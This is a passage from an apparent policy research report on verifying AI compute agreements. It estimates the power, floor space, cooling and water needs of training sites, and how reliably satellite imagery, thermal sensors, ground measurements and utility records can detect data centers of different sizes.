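Gains from algorithmic progress multiply with the 40% yearly improvement in chip efficiency. Starting from the baseline, the table shows the power needed for a 100-day run in later years, first for the same number of FLOP and then for a model of the same quality. The slow and fast columns use the two ends of Tadepalli's range.

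| Years later | Same FLOP | Same quality, slow progress (1.5-fold) | Same quality, 3-fold | Same quality, fast progress (7.5-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 188 MW | 188 MW | 188 MW | 188 MW |
| 1 | 134 MW | 90 MW | 45 MW | 18 MW |
| 2 | 96 MW | 43 MW | 11 MW | 1.7 MW |
| 3 | 69 MW | 20 MW | 2.5 MW | 0.2 MW |

A run with a fixed budget takes almost nine years to fall below 10 megawatts. A run that trains a model of fixed quality falls below that level in about two years at the central rate, four years at the slow rate and 15 months at the fast rate. The starting point may be too high, because the baseline uses Grok 4's budget and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

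A fixed compute threshold in an agreement therefore allows better models every year. To keep banning the same capability, the parties would have to lower the threshold about threefold a year, and the sites they were looking for would shrink even faster.

### Why the frontier does not shrink with it

The leading companies use better methods to build a better model with as much computing as they can get, rather than to build last year's model more cheaply. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows 5-fold each year. More efficient chips offset only part of that growth, so a frontier run of fixed length needs about 3.6 times as much power as the year before.

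Suppose one developer keeps its site at 188 megawatts. With better chips and methods, its effective computing grows by a factor of 4.2 each year. Rivals on the long-run trend have the same methods and increase their FLOP fivefold each year, so their effective computing grows by a factor of 15. After two years, the rivals are ahead by a factor of almost 13. Better methods don't help the developer catch up, because its rivals have them too.

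Growth in the size of single training runs may have slowed, since Grok 4 is still the largest in Epoch AI's summary and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140–210 million. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. A single final run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 2% of that spending.

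Anthropic's final runs could therefore fit on fairly small sites, but its total computing capacity could not. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. A verifier trying to stop a company from keeping up with the frontier can look for research capacity on that scale. Stopping someone from training one model as good as today's requires finding a much smaller site, with less time to find it each year.

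## Floor space and waste heat at each size of site

The area of a training site depends on its power, how tightly the operator can pack the chips, and how the site gets rid of heat. On H100s, the baseline run's 145,000 chips need about 17,000 square metres of computer room, a little over two football pitches. On Nvidia's newest racks, in 8-bit arithmetic, the same run fits in about 900 square metres. The room shrinks twentyfold but the power only ninefold, so the chillers, generators and substation take up a larger share of the smaller site.

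### How much power fits in a rack

Rack density is the power that the equipment in one rack draws. It has risen more than fivefold for Nvidia's AI systems since the H100.

| Rack | GPUs | Maximum power per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Four H100 servers | 32 | 41 kW |
| Four B300 servers | 32 | about 56 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 132 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 142 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 227–240 kW |

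The H100 figure comes from NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* and the B300 figure from NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. Schneider Electric, a maker of power and cooling equipment, has designs for GB200 racks of up to 132 kilowatts, according to TechFinitive's *The real message behind Schneider Electric and Nvidia's new blueprint*. The trade publication Converge Digest gives 142 kilowatts for Schneider's GB300 design. For Rubin, the cooling system in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* can remove 227 kilowatts per rack, while GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows up to 240.

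Operators pack chips tightly because short links between them speed up training. NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure* limits the main network cables in the H100 design to 50 metres, so the racks of one cluster have to be close together.

Cooling limits how densely chips can be packed. NVIDIA specifies about 4.4 cubic metres of air a minute for each kilowatt of H100 equipment. At that rate, a 227-kilowatt rack would need about 1,000 cubic metres a minute, moving through the front of the cabinet at 35 km/h. The densest racks therefore use liquid cooling. An operator with weak air cooling can instead put one H100 server in each rack rather than four, but the room then needs 3.4 times as many racks, including those for network equipment, for the same chips and power.

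Nvidia has announced a still denser rack, called Kyber. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that Kyber would draw 600 kilowatts and arrive in the second half of 2027, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. Glenn Lockwood, who photographed the prototype at Nvidia's 2025 conference, describes a second rack beside it that handled power and cooling. Spread over both racks, the power draw averages 300 kilowatts per rack, only about a third more than Rubin's.

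The Kyber rack's arrival date is in dispute. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, relayed a SemiAnalysis report that attributed the delay to problems with a circuit board inside the rack. A day later, Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*, reported Nvidia's denial. Either way, Rubin's density is a sensible upper limit for sites that open before late 2027.

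### From megawatts to computer-room area

NVIDIA recommends racks 0.8 metres wide and 1.2 metres deep, which cover just under one square metre. People and air also need aisles in front of and behind each row. If the aisles are 1.2 metres wide and neighbouring rows share them, each rack accounts for about 1.9 square metres. Cross-aisles, power panels and cooling units bring this to perhaps 3 square metres, though this figure is an assumption and a tight layout could use less space.

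In the H100 design, eight racks of AI servers need two more racks for switches, storage and management. The components NVIDIA lists for a 127-server cluster draw a total of 1,442 kilowatts at peak, an average of 36 kilowatts per rack across 40 racks.

Rubin needs more supporting racks. GIGABYTE lists a 576-GPU system as "8+12" racks. The GPUs fill eight, so the other 12 presumably hold network, storage and cooling equipment. At 227 kilowatts per GPU rack, plus 14% for the shared equipment, the 20 racks average about 100 kilowatts each.

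The table converts installed facility power into computer-room area, with a PUE of 1.2 and 3 square metres per rack.

| Installed facility power | Ordinary racks (10 kW) | H100 racks (36 kW on average) | Rubin racks (100 kW on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 250 m² | 70 m² | 24 m² |
| 10 MW | 2,500 m² | 690 m² | 240 m² |
| 100 MW | 25,000 m² | 6,900 m² | 2,400 m² |
| 1,000 MW | 250,000 m² | 69,000 m² | 24,000 m² |

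A Rubin rack draws more than five times as much power as an H100 rack, but the room shrinks only to about a third of the size because the supporting racks also take up floor space. A design without supporting racks would need about 10 square metres per megawatt, so the figures in the Rubin column are uncertain by about a factor of two.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite roughly 2,000 square metres for a 10-megawatt facility with 10,000 H100s. This is nearly three times the table's figure, partly because 10,000 H100s draw about 13 megawatts on average in training and fill about 390 racks, or 1,200 square metres. The remaining 800 square metres seems a fair allowance for the batteries, switchgear, pumps, corridors and offices that a building also contains.

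The floor space for a particular run is easier to estimate from the number of chips. The baseline's 145,000 H100s fill about 4,500 racks and need another 1,100 for supporting equipment, which together take up the 17,000 square metres. If the run lasts a year, 40,000 H100s are enough, and they need 4,700 square metres. The 100-day run takes about 8,300 Rubin GPUs using 8-bit arithmetic. These fill 115 racks and need about 170 more for supporting equipment, for a total of 860 square metres.

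### The ground outside the computer room

Cooling units, diesel backup generators and a substation that lowers the voltage of the incoming electricity usually stand outside the building. Packing the chips more tightly doesn't reduce how much of this equipment is needed, because a 10-megawatt site still has to supply 10 megawatts of electricity and remove 10 megawatts of heat.

The areas in this rough budget for the site are allowances based on common equipment sizes, with space for airflow and maintenance.

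| Part of a 10 MW site | With H100 racks | With Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|
| Computer room | 690 m² | 240 m² |
| Ten 1 MW air-cooled chillers, 50 m² each | 500 m² | 500 m² |
| Five 2.5 MW generators, 85 m² each | 425 m² | 425 m² |
| Substation | 500 m² | 500 m² |
| Total | 2,115 m² | 1,665 m² |

The denser racks reduce the computer room by 65% and the total by 21%. Real sites could differ a good deal from these figures, because some have few generators or none, and cooling towers need much less ground than air-cooled chillers. But the outdoor equipment would still cover more ground than the Rubin racks even if the allowances were twice the true figures.

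The largest sites show the same pattern. Epoch AI found plans for 238 diesel generators at one data center in Amazon's Project Rainier, which serves Anthropic. At 85 square metres each, they would cover about 20,000 square metres, nearly as much as the computer room for a gigawatt of Rubin racks.

The plot of land is larger still. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometres) for a planned 1.2 gigawatts, or nearly 3,000 square metres per megawatt. At the densities in the table, the computer rooms would take up only 1–2% of the land. Much of the rest is unrelated to the number of chips. Abilene has its own gas-fired power plant, and a developer may buy land for later expansion or because it is cheap. Land area is therefore a poor measure of a site's power and almost useless for estimating the minimum footprint.

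### Why nearly all the electricity becomes heat

A chip does no lasting mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so the electrical energy that switches its transistors ends up as heat in the silicon and wiring. Fans and pumps move air and water, but friction soon turns that motion into heat as well. The light that carries data out through optical fibres removes negligible power.

Manufacturers therefore treat a server's power draw and heat output as equal. NVIDIA lists an H100 server's power at 10,200 watts and its heat load at 34,804 BTU per hour, which is the same rate in the units used for air conditioning. A site that draws an average of 188 megawatts also releases an average of 188 megawatts of heat throughout the run.

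In a liquid-cooled rack, heat first passes from the chips to the coolant through metal cold plates. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the coolant for Rubin as three parts water to one part propylene glycol. It can enter the servers at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. A rack needs nearly six litres of coolant a second to carry away 227 kilowatts with a 10-degree rise.

The coolant then flows to a distribution unit, which pumps it around the racks and passes its heat to a separate loop of water through thin metal walls. The unit in GIGABYTE's system can transfer 1,800 kilowatts, nearly the full load of eight racks. Rubin servers have no fans. Earlier liquid-cooled servers had cold plates only on the processors and used fans to cool everything else, so their buildings also needed air cooling.

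The water loop carries the heat out of the building, where one of three kinds of equipment usually releases it:

- A cooling tower exposes water to moving air, and part of the water evaporates. Evaporation cools the rest. In most designs, a chiller inside the building works as a refrigerator and passes the heat to the tower's water.
- An air-cooled chiller is also a refrigerator, but its fans blow outside air over hot coils and no water evaporates.
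- A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans and no refrigeration.

Some sites could also release heat into a river. Epoch AI points out that this can harm wildlife and that the US Clean Water Act regulates it. Others may sell the heat to nearby buildings, though this doesn't reduce the amount of heat the site produces.

### Water, power and space

Evaporating one kilogram of water at about 30°C takes 2.43 megajoules. A tower that removes 10 megawatts by evaporation alone therefore needs

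10 / 2.43 = 4.1 kilograms of water per second

or about 355 cubic metres a day. (The value for boiling water, 2.26 megajoules, gives a little over 380 cubic metres.) It would take a dozen large tanker lorries a day to deliver that much, so a site of this size needs a mains connection, a well or a river.

NVIDIA puts the water use of conventional cooling tower systems at 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or 270 cubic metres a day for 10 megawatts. This agrees well with the formula if NVIDIA's figure refers to installed capacity, since the formula gives 210–285 cubic metres a day at the 60–80% of capacity that Epoch AI finds typical. Two smaller effects also change water use. It rises because operators drain some of a tower's water to stop salts building up, and it falls on cold days because part of the heat warms the air without evaporating water.

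Water use is proportional to heat, so the total for a training run depends on its energy use, not its duration. The baseline's 450 gigawatt-hours would evaporate about 670,000 cubic metres of water, which is 6,700 cubic metres a day over 100 days or about 900 a day over two years.

Dry cooling avoids this water use but needs much more air. A cubic metre of air that warms by 10°C carries away about 12 kilojoules, so removing 10 megawatts takes 830 cubic metres of air a second. If the air passes through the fans at 8 metres a second, the fan openings must cover about 100 square metres. Google's towers in Omaha remove about 15 megawatts through each 5.5-metre fan, or 10 megawatts for every 16 square metres. Moist air leaving a tower carries several times as much heat as the same volume of dry air.

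Cooling towers also take up much less ground. Even if a tower's base is three times the area of its fan, cooling 10 megawatts takes about 50 square metres, compared with 500 for the air-cooled chillers in the budget above. The tower's chillers and pumps need room indoors, which offsets some of that saving.

The amount of power dry cooling uses depends on the coolant temperature. A dry cooler works only while the outside air is colder than the coolant. H100 servers take in air at no more than 30°C, so in hot weather their building needs refrigeration, and the compressors use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that air cooling tends to have a higher peak PUE than evaporative cooling. If air cooling raised the peak PUE from 1.2 to 1.4, a site with 10 megawatts of IT power would need 14 megawatts of supply instead of 12.

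Rubin changes this because air at 35°C can still cool a liquid that leaves the rack at 55°C. NVIDIA expects sites with dry coolers to use almost no water and to need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates. NVIDIA is promoting its own product, though, and acknowledges that cooling a data center in Phoenix is very different from cooling one in the Scottish Highlands. The 1% also refers only to how long the chillers run. An operator who needs them on the three hottest days of the year still has to install them, so the site may look much the same from above.

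### What the cooling equipment looks like at each size

Operators choose cooling equipment partly by cost, and the cheapest type depends on the site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the usual equipment at three sizes, using manufacturers' designs and a US government survey of commercial buildings.

| Facility power | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
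| 100 kW | Two to six indoor units with outdoor condensers | 43% have packaged air conditioning of this kind |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers, but these buildings contain 19% of all floor space |
| 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² have a tower, and 3% of smaller ones |

At 100 kilowatts, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its condensers look like those of any shop or small office. At 1 megawatt, the chillers are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, the same kind that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use.

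Cooling towers are only economic above 5–10 megawatts. Other buildings with cooling towers are mostly very large. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual because a building that small would not normally produce so much heat. The ratio of cooling equipment to floor area is therefore a better sign of a data center than the equipment alone, and denser racks increase that ratio.

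Above 100 megawatts, cooling equipment takes up much of the site. Each building at Abilene has about 147 megawatts of facility power, with rows of 24-fan air-cooled chillers alongside it.

The boundaries between these sizes depend on prices and designs, so they can move. Supermicro's plan for Rubin uses 1-megawatt cooling towers in 5-megawatt blocks, so a site near the lower end of the economic range may have towers. With Rubin's warmer coolant, a 10-megawatt site in a cool climate may have only a field of dry coolers, without towers or chillers.

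Newer chips also change how much computing each row of the table represents. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100s. One of Supermicro's 5-megawatt blocks holds 1,152 Rubin GPUs, which together match the 8-bit speed of about 10,000 H100s. With as many GPUs per megawatt as NVIDIA's 100-megawatt plan, which relies on power-management software, the same GPUs would draw 2.9 megawatts. Cooling towers clearly pay for themselves at 10 megawatts, but air-cooled equipment is a normal choice at either of the smaller sizes. The computer room would need about 40 racks and 120 square metres.

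The same thing has happened at the bottom of the table. A single Rubin rack matches about 640 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, more than six times as many as the 100-kilowatt container holds. It needs more than twice the container's cooling, but ordinary commercial equipment can still provide that.

### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

Because cooling equipment has to match the heat, its size is evidence of a site's power. Epoch AI has turned this into a method for sites whose owners publish little. An analyst looks at a high-resolution satellite or aerial image, identifies the type of cooling unit, and counts the units and their fans. The analyst also measures the diameter of the fans and the floor area of each unit. Statistical models, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, convert these measurements into a capacity per unit. Two formulas then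 give the power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling equipment must remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers, and the cooling overhead accounts for this extra heat. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Assigning a site to the wrong group changes its estimated facility power by about 17%.

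One building at Google's Omaha data center has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model's estimate of their total capacity is 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

This is a good check on the capacity of the towers, but not on how much of that capacity the site uses. If Google installed spare cooling capacity for failures or for hotter chips later, a verifier who assumed every tower was working at full load would overestimate how much computing hardware is inside.

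Epoch AI gives several measures of the method's error:

- According to product specifications, the true capacity of a unit can be up to twice or as little as half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it.
- In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the actual cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right.
- Where it had some other reference, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.
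- Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

A site estimated at 100 megawatts has a four-in-five chance of being between 71 and 140 megawatts. The 77–118% result overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors. Some of the references are themselves estimates. A factor of 1.4 either way is a twofold range, though Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) calls the margins "surprisingly narrow", which is fair for a method that works from photographs. The method has been used mostly on very large sites, so its accuracy is less certain at 10 megawatts, where a site may have only a handful of units.

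The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They rejected that figure as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were condensers. The estimate was too high because a cooling tower removes several times as much heat per square metre of fan as an air-cooled condenser. As dry coolers become more common, analysts will also have to distinguish them from chillers.

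Other evidence can reveal such errors. A disclosed chip count gives a more reliable estimate than the cooling equipment. Air-quality permits list the backup generators and their power, although the largest sites increasingly have less backup than their peak load. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates from company reports, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

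The method can't yet measure every building. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, and a single building can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model. It expects the design to become less practical as racks get denser, but an operator with older or less densely packed chips could keep using it.

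## What satellites, thermal imagers and grid data can find

A data center that uses less power gives off less heat and has fewer cooling units beside it. Below some power level, a sensor or data source either misses the site or also flags thousands of ordinary buildings. The detection threshold is the lowest facility power at which a sensor or data source reliably finds a data center.

The table gives approximate thresholds for sites whose owners are not hiding them. Only the 10-megawatt figure for commercial photographs comes from a test on sites of different sizes, and that test included just four small ones.

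| Method | What it measures | Resolution | Approximate detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free satellite photographs | Reflected sunlight | 10 m | Large construction sites, whatever their power |
| Commercial satellite photographs | Reflected sunlight | 0.3–0.5 m | 10 MW |
| Public thermal satellites | Infrared radiation from surfaces | 70–100 m | 40–75 MW (estimate) |
| Commercial thermal satellites | Infrared radiation from surfaces | 3.5 m | Perhaps 1 MW as a warm spot of unknown purpose (estimate) |
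| Thermometers on the ground | Air temperature | Within about 500 m of the site | Unknown; tested at 36–169 MW |
| Utility records | Electricity use | One customer | 10 MW stands out, but many customers use that much |

### Photographs from orbit

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10-metre resolution, meaning each pixel covers a square of ground 10 metres wide. A 2,000-square-metre building, which could hold about 10 megawatts of H100s, fills only 20 pixels. The images are detailed enough to follow land clearing and new buildings, but not to make out the equipment outside.

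The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends pixels of 50 centimetres or less for identifying the main features of a large data center. The small fans on air-cooled chillers only become distinct with pixels smaller than about 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, imaging a country the size of China once would cost more than $140 million, so it makes sense to start from a list of suspected sites.

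Epoch AI identifies data centers by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Generators are narrow boxes without fans, arranged in neat rows. A substation is usually a grey lot full of thin metal frames, although in hot countries it may be indoors. A warehouse can be as large as a data center, but it has loading bays and trucks around it instead of this equipment.

Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI. They also expect some difficulty telling data centers from other industrial buildings.

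The 10-megawatt threshold comes from an image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program sorts images by whether they show a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The perfect score means more if the test included many larger sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number. A classifier that normally misses a quarter of such sites would have a 6% chance of recognising them all if there were ten, and practically no chance if there were 50.

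The four misses are weak evidence too. A classifier that recognises half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in 16. These four were the only sites below 10 megawatts, and none was above 3.2, so the true threshold could be anywhere between those two figures. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5–10 megawatts, which suggests that the threshold is in the upper part of that range.

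Nobody was hiding the data centers in Clymer's sample, so the result is weak evidence about a site that its owner is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, which is essential for a search. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, a search of a million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms.

### Two sites followed during construction and operation

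The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check what the owners of two large, publicly known sites had said about them.

In October 2024, the data center company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement confirms this, showing a perimeter and a strip of disturbed ground. A sharper image from May already shows two fenced construction yards.

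Khazna's later statements were less accurate. On April 21, 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists says that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

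The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where the analysts identified three substations. The local utility had published the capacities of two of them, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third was about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the analysts assumed it had the same capacity, which matched the utility's plans. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300.

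Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 also exposed a permit violation at Colossus, showing 35 gas turbines when xAI had permission for only 15. The company began removing turbines after complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

In both cases the analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, or to monitoring them once they are running, because little changes outside a finished building. Its methods are meant for sites of at least 50–100 megawatts. Smaller ones may be in existing buildings, where there may be little construction to see. A new data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, which gives satellites many chances to photograph the work.

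Radar satellites can follow construction through cloud and at night because they send out microwaves and record the reflections.

Analysts rely heavily on documents. For example, when published satellite images don't reveal a known data center's exact location, Epoch AI's staff search text sources and often find the address in a permit. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry whose conclusion that 110,000 GB200 chips were running was based on an image of apparently connected turbines and earlier tweets by Elon Musk.

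As of November 2025, the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A determined search could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used only public sources. A government would have more staff, more images and access to confidential records.

### Heat measured from above

A thermal sensor estimates a surface's temperature from the infrared radiation the surface emits. Landsat, a public satellite programme, measures surface temperature to within about 3°C, in 100-metre pixels, every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating heat in cities. HotSat-2, a satellite run by the British company SatVu, has 3.5-metre pixels and can work by day or night, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). One Landsat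 pixel covers as much ground as about 800 HotSat-2 pixels.

A pixel shows roughly the average temperature of everything inside it, so a small warm object barely changes the reading of a large pixel. The table shows the estimated effect for air-cooled chillers that take up 50 square metres per megawatt. The chillers are assumed to look 8–14°C warmer than their surroundings, because the air leaving such equipment was that much warmer at four data centers near Phoenix.

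| Facility power | Area of chillers | Share of one Landsat pixel | Warming of that pixel | HotSat-2 pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 5,000 m² | 50% | 4–7°C | 410 |
| 10 MW | 500 m² | 5% | 0.4–0.7°C | 41 |
| 1 MW | 50 m² | 0.5% | 0.04–0.07°C | 4 |
| 0.1 MW | 5 m² | 0.05% | under 0.01°C | less than one |

Chillers would have to fill between a fifth and two fifths of a Landsat pixel to warm it by 3°C, which takes roughly 40–75 megawatts. The threshold is higher at most sites because they spread their chillers over several pixels, but analysts can lower it by averaging many images or comparing a pixel with its neighbours. Cooling towers are harder to detect than chillers because they need about a tenth as much ground and evaporation keeps them cooler.

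HotSat-2's pixels are small enough to separate a 1-megawatt site's chillers from the roof and car park, but a four-pixel warm spot could just as well be a supermarket's refrigeration plant. Images taken at night are more useful because buildings can be 20–35°C hotter than grass on a sunny day, and a dark warehouse roof may look hotter than a working chiller.

Temperature changes over a day might help identify a data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest that its temperature may stay within a narrow range because its chips and cooling run constantly. An analyst would need images from several times of day to check this, but a Landsat satellite passes at about the same local time on each visit. One satellite would pass about six times during a 100-day training run, compared with about 23 times during a year-long run, and cloud would block many of those views.

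SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises that the company's thermal images can show when a data center starts operating. This seems plausible for a large site but still needs an independent test. SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is hard to believe because infrared cameras can't see through cloud. Public research on the question is at an early stage. In their November 2025 poster, *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector*, Friedland and Holloway still listed tracking the heat of several data centers over time as future work.

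### What measurements on the ground found

The best direct evidence of data-center heat comes from temperature measurements taken from cars. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed study in which David Sailor and colleagues drove several vehicles fitted with fast temperature sensors around four mostly air-cooled data centers near Phoenix between June and October 2025. The data centers had capacities from 36 to 169 megawatts, and the team measured air temperatures upwind and downwind of them at the same time.

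The downwind air was 0.7–0.9°C warmer on average and 2.2°C warmer at most. The researchers could detect the effect up to about 500 metres from the edge of a site. But in an interview relayed by Construction Dive, Sailor described the results as anecdotal because they depend heavily on wind and turbulence.

This method could help a verifier confirm that a suspected building is in use, but it is poorly suited to searching because someone has to get within 500 metres on the downwind side. The signal would also be weaker at smaller sites. If the warming is proportional to power, a 10-megawatt site would warm the air only about a quarter as much as the 36-megawatt site did, and ordinary temperature differences between streets could easily hide that.

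*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), a better-known satellite study, reported much larger effects. It compared surface temperatures before and after data centers opened, using NASA data on a 500-metre grid and more than 6,700 data points. It found an average rise of about 2°C, with some warming as far as 10 kilometres away. If the chips caused this, public satellites could detect fairly small sites.

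Waste heat from the computers almost certainly didn't cause most of the warming. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, points out that most of the sites were around 10–20 megawatts and that concrete roofs and car parks alone could explain the warming. The blogger Andy Masley makes the same argument, calculating that if buildings and paving are 20°C hotter than the grass they replace, covering a tenth of a 500-metre grid cell raises its average temperature by 2°C.

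Masley also calculates that waste heat from a 100-megawatt data center can supply at most 12.5 watts per square metre to a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometres. If all of that heat reached the ground, it would warm the surface by about 1°C. Masley estimates that only 2–5% of it would reach the ground, warming the surface by 0.02–0.05°C.

In Marinoni and colleagues' data, the temperature jumps in the month a site opens and then stays level, which doesn't fit either explanation well. Builders build the roofs and car parks before then, and operators usually fill a data center with computers over months or years. Masley has no good explanation but suspects that the opening dates are unreliable. Until someone compares the data centers with warehouses of the same size, the study can't show that a satellite detected computing.

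### Why heat per square metre matters

The dispute depends on the difference between total power and power per unit area. A site's total power determines how much heat it releases, but how clearly a sensor can detect that heat depends on the area over which the heat is spread or averaged. The table gives the power per unit area for a 10-megawatt site with H100 racks and air-cooled chillers.

| Area over which 10 MW is averaged | Heat per square metre |
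|---|---|
| The building and its outdoor equipment, 2,100 m² | 4,700 W |
| One Landsat pixel, 10,000 m² | 1,000 W |
| One cell of a 500-metre grid, 250,000 m² | 40 W |
| A circle with a radius of 500 m, 785,000 m² | 13 W |

By Sailor's figures, midday summer sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, and a city's waste heat is typically 10–20. A good-sized data center releases 2,000–6,000 watts per square metre. The 10-megawatt site is therefore an extreme source of heat at close range, but averaged over its neighbourhood it adds about as much heat as a city typically does.

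A small site can use more power per square metre than a large one. At its planned capacity, OpenAI's Abilene campus will average about 340 watts per square metre across its whole plot, less than a tenth of the 10-megawatt site's figure. Abilene is easy to find because it fills hundreds of pixels.

Fans remove the concentrated heat as a large flow of slightly warmed air, so the roof doesn't glow in an infrared image. A thermal satellite doesn't register most of that warmed air. To release 4,700 watts per square metre by itself, a plain roof would have to be more than 300°C hotter than its surroundings, because an outdoor surface in a light breeze loses only about 10–15 watts per square metre for each degree of difference. When a site's power doubles, the operator usually adds more cooling units at about the same temperature, so the warm patch gets larger but not much hotter.

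### Electricity records and false alarms

A utility measures how much electricity each customer uses and when. A ten-megawatt load is easy to notice, since it is roughly what 10,000 homes use. A data center also uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night.

Many other businesses have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each. At 1 megawatt, the list also includes cold-storage warehouses, hospitals, hotels and telephone exchanges.

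There are also plenty of legitimate data centers. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide were above 10 megawatts, and thought this range was probably too low. They put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

Suppose there is one hidden training site, and a verifier has a test of electricity records that correctly flags such a site 95% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of other steady loads. The table uses the upper ends of Pilz and Heim's ranges. The numbers of other customers are assumptions.

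| | Search above 10 MW | Search above 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate data centers | 1,325 | 30,000 |
| Other steady loads (assumed) | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False alarms | 166 | 51,500 |
| Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one | 1 in 176 | 1 in 54,000 |
| False alarms after a second, independent test of the same quality | 8 | 2,600 |

An inspection team that checked one site a day would need less than six months to clear the 166 false alarms, but 141 years to clear 51,500. The test is equally accurate in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the number of ordinary customers.

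A real search could do better than this, because under an agreement the verifier would already have a list of declared data centers, and a smelter is easy to recognise. A second kind of evidence also removes most of the false alarms, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. Images and power records are only partly independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as independent, because both become less distinctive as a site gets smaller.

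Access to utility records is a bigger limitation. A foreign government can photograph a site from orbit without permission, but it needs the cooperation of the utility or the host government to see those records. The records also leave out electricity that a site generates itself, although on-site gas turbines are visible from above, as they were in Memphis.

### Rapid swings in power

Large training runs have a more distinctive electrical pattern than a flat load because their chips pause and resume together. This caused power swings of tens of megawatts when Meta trained Llama 3.

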